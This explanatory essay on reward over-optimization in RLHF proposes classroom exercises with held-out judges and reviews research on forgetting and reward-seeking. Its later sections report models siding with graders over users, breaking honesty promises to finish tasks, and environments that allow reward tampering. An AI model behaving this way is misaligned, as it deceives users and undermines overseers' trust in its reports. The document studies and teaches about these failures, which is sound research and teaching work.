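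Policy size has no simple relationship to reward hacking. A more capable policy can more easily earn reward by doing the task as intended, which can delay hacking, but it can also carry out more difficult exploits. In RLHF, larger policies are often trained with larger reward models. A fair classroom comparison would use the same reward model for every policy, tune the learning rate separately for each size and compare policies at the same KL divergence.

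Students would also need several runs at each size. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to estimate the median onset in five others with identical settings, the estimate was off by 23.5 percent on average. With one run at each size, as in the student project, students cannot separate the effect of size from chance.

### A replacement exercise

The classroom change proposed earlier, a learned reward with a better judge held back for the final test, would suit summarization, because a short summary is easy to read and students can check it against the original post. An exercise could have these steps:

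1. Choose a model with about a billion parameters that has already learned to write summaries. Test it on unrelated skills, such as arithmetic, short programming problems and instructions that a program can check.
2. Train a reward model on 2,000 preference pairs. Keep several hundred other pairs to measure how often it agrees with the recorded choices.
3. Train the policy well past the point where its summaries look good, saving copies along the way. Log the reward, KL divergence, length and share of unfinished summaries.
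4. Ask a stronger model, which took no part in training, to compare each saved policy's summaries with those of the starting model. Show each pair in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever summary comes first.
5. Repeat the tests of unrelated skills.
6. Run the exercise again with 20,000 preference pairs, or with new pairs written by the trained policy.

The main result would be a plot of the reward model's score and the judge's win rate against KL divergence. If the score keeps rising after the win rate starts to fall, the student has produced over-optimization and can see where it began. Repeating the run with more data would show whether the decline comes later. Using pairs from the trained policy would test whether a reward model needs fresh judgments as the policy's writing changes.

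What the plot means depends on who labels the training pairs. If people do, the two curves could separate because the reward model makes mistakes or because people's preferences differ from the judge's ratings. If the stronger model labels the pairs as well as judging the results, as the gold model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, any disagreement comes from the reward model or the judge's inconsistency. Those results are easier to interpret, but the exercise then leaves out the disagreements among people that make real RLHF difficult.

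Students would need enough comparisons to tell a real change from noise. With 100 comparisons and a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a rise to 55 percent could easily be chance. With 400 comparisons, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. A skill test of 100 questions could likewise miss a loss of a few points.

A policy's win rate can rise only because its summaries get longer. Suppose the judge prefers long summaries 60 percent of the time and short ones 40 percent, whichever policy wrote them. If training raises the share of long summaries from 20 to 80 percent, the overall win rate rises from 44 to 56 percent, although neither the long summaries nor the short ones have improved. The exercise should therefore also compare summaries of similar length, which would show no improvement in this case.

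#### Tools and cost

Tinker, a model-training service from Thinking Machines, has a recipe that a course could build on. Its RLHF page describes supervised training on human-written examples, then a preference model trained on Anthropic's comparisons, and finally reinforcement learning. Students can work through all three stages in an interactive notebook. The recipe trains a general assistant, so a summarization course would need to replace the data.

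Unlike the methods described so far, the recipe uses a preference model to compare every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four answers and consistent preferences, the rewards could be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Without ties, the rewards always average 0.5, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. The average therefore stays flat even if all the answers get better or worse. To follow progress, students would also have to compare the policy's answers with a fixed set, such as those from the supervised model.

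None of these sources says how much computing time the full exercise would take, but Deng and colleagues' figures offer a rough guide. A reinforcement-learning run took about 13 hours of A100 graphics-card time for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49 for the 4-billion-parameter one, or about 3 and 12 hours on the four cards they used. Those runs trained on code, and the figures don't include a reward model or an outside judge. The film-review exercise, by comparison, takes about two hours on one card.

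A course with less computing time could skip the training. Hugging Face released the supervised models, reward models and trained policies from all four runs at each size, including the failures. Students could download a good and a bad policy and predict from the training records alone which one writes better summaries. They could then check their prediction by reading the summaries and asking a judge.

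*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) shows that a small team can also use Tinker for a more ambitious project. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced an OpenAI result in which training on realistic scenarios improved a model's behavior on other alignment tests. Their run on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model used 100 steps of 32 prompts with 16 responses each, for a total of 51,200 responses, twice as many as the finished TRL sentiment model was trained on. Results on two other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve. An instructor should therefore test a new exercise on the exact model that students will use.

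*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests that small experiments are useful when a behavior arises in them as it plausibly could in the model of interest. The replacement exercise comes closer to this standard than an exercise with a film-review classifier, because its flaw comes from limited preference data, as it could in chat training. Still, a billion-parameter model that writes summaries has few chances to flatter anyone or defend a false argument, and its exploits may be as easy to spot as words without spaces.

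### What one task leaves out

Better rewards and judges still measure performance on the task the policy trains on. Chat developers also need to know how training affects the model's other abilities. The film-review exercise usually doesn't test this, but it could do so without a larger model.

#### Side effects of the prompts

Failed trials of Rufus-Air's RLHF stage show how much the choice of prompts matters. Training on all of HH-RLHF harmed coding and instruction following, so Chang and colleagues dropped the examples with missing or degenerate responses, about a third of the dataset. This stage used only the prompts, so the bad responses could not have taught the policy anything directly, but their prompts may have been poorly suited to scoring by the reward model.

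The HelpSteer3 prompts slowed the growth in reward and worsened both scientific reasoning and instruction following. Prompts for instruction following and agent tasks did not suit this stage either, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met a complicated set of requirements. More varied prompts help only if the reward model can score the answers reliably.

Chang and colleagues give no scores for these failed runs, so the size of the losses is unknown. In the successful run, the tests that stayed within 1.3 points covered only mathematics and instruction following. They did not cover coding or science, two of the areas that had got worse in the failed runs. The finished model scored 75.6 percent on a graduate-level science test, up from 73.5 percent after the reasoning stage, which suggests no large lasting loss in science. But the team reports no science score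 from just before RLHF, so the effect of RLHF alone is uncertain.

#### Forgetting and KL divergence

A model can lose old skills even when nothing in the new reward discourages them, because training on the new task changes parameters that the old skills also depend on. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and robot-control models. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

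The researchers attribute the difference to which solution each method tends to find. Many policies may solve a new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the current policy already writes, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Supervised training fits the model to examples from elsewhere, which may pull it much further away.

This gives students a use for the KL curve besides looking for reward hacking. They could train several policies to the same reward, by different methods or with different penalties, and check whether those with higher KL divergence have forgotten more. Even GPT-2 would work for this, since students can measure how well it predicts news articles before and after training on film reviews.

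KL divergence does not show which skill a model will lose, so a developer still has to test the skills that matter. Chang and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of their failed runs, so nobody can check whether it would have predicted even the total damage.

#### Habits that work across many tasks

A model trained on many tasks may also learn a general habit of working out what its grader wants. Researchers call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. This is not reward hacking, because the model behaves as intended, but it does so only because it expects a higher reward.

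Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models conflicting beliefs about the two. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating for example that graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. They then trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a feature of the code, the measure is

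gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers needed both parties in the documents because a model told only what graders like might assume that users like it too. They used training instead of a prompt because a model might recognize the prompt as a test.

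The researchers first tested the method on models trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of these other parties, the model's preferences changed little during training.

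Another test measured how often the model would break a promise of honesty to finish a task. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after reading that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 percent after reading that they reward honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Reading that graders reward finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late version and 2 in the early one.

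The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from coding tasks and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents about honesty may also have made both versions more honest, since the early version broke its promise less often after either set than it had before. The runs do not separate the effect of varied tasks from the effect of more training. They also provide little evidence about a released chat model, which would have had safety training.

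*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a student project from ARENA's ninth course, tried to repeat the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this does not refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

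#### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when reward-seeking should win out over habits suited to particular tasks. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose each update doubles the odds of any behavior it rewards. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment has odds of 1 to 100, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards has odds of 1 to 10,000. After 20 updates in a single environment, both odds have doubled 20 times, so the trick's are still 100 times higher. If the same 20 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's odds double only twice and reach 4 to 100. The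 general habit's odds still double 20 times and reach about 105 to 1.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers have tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines, and they hope such measurements will help settle questions that people now argue about mostly in qualitative terms. It is still an open question whether more varied training favors reward-seeking in chat models trained with a learned preference model.

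The film-review exercise cannot test the hypothesis about variety, because the policy can succeed in every case by writing praise. A course could offer more variety with small environments like those in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which trains models on four games with different loopholes, including one that allows tampering with the reward. Students could train one policy on a single game and another on three, then compare how quickly each finds the flaw in a game it has not seen. GPT-2 would be a poor choice, since a model needs some understanding of graders before it can reason about what they reward.
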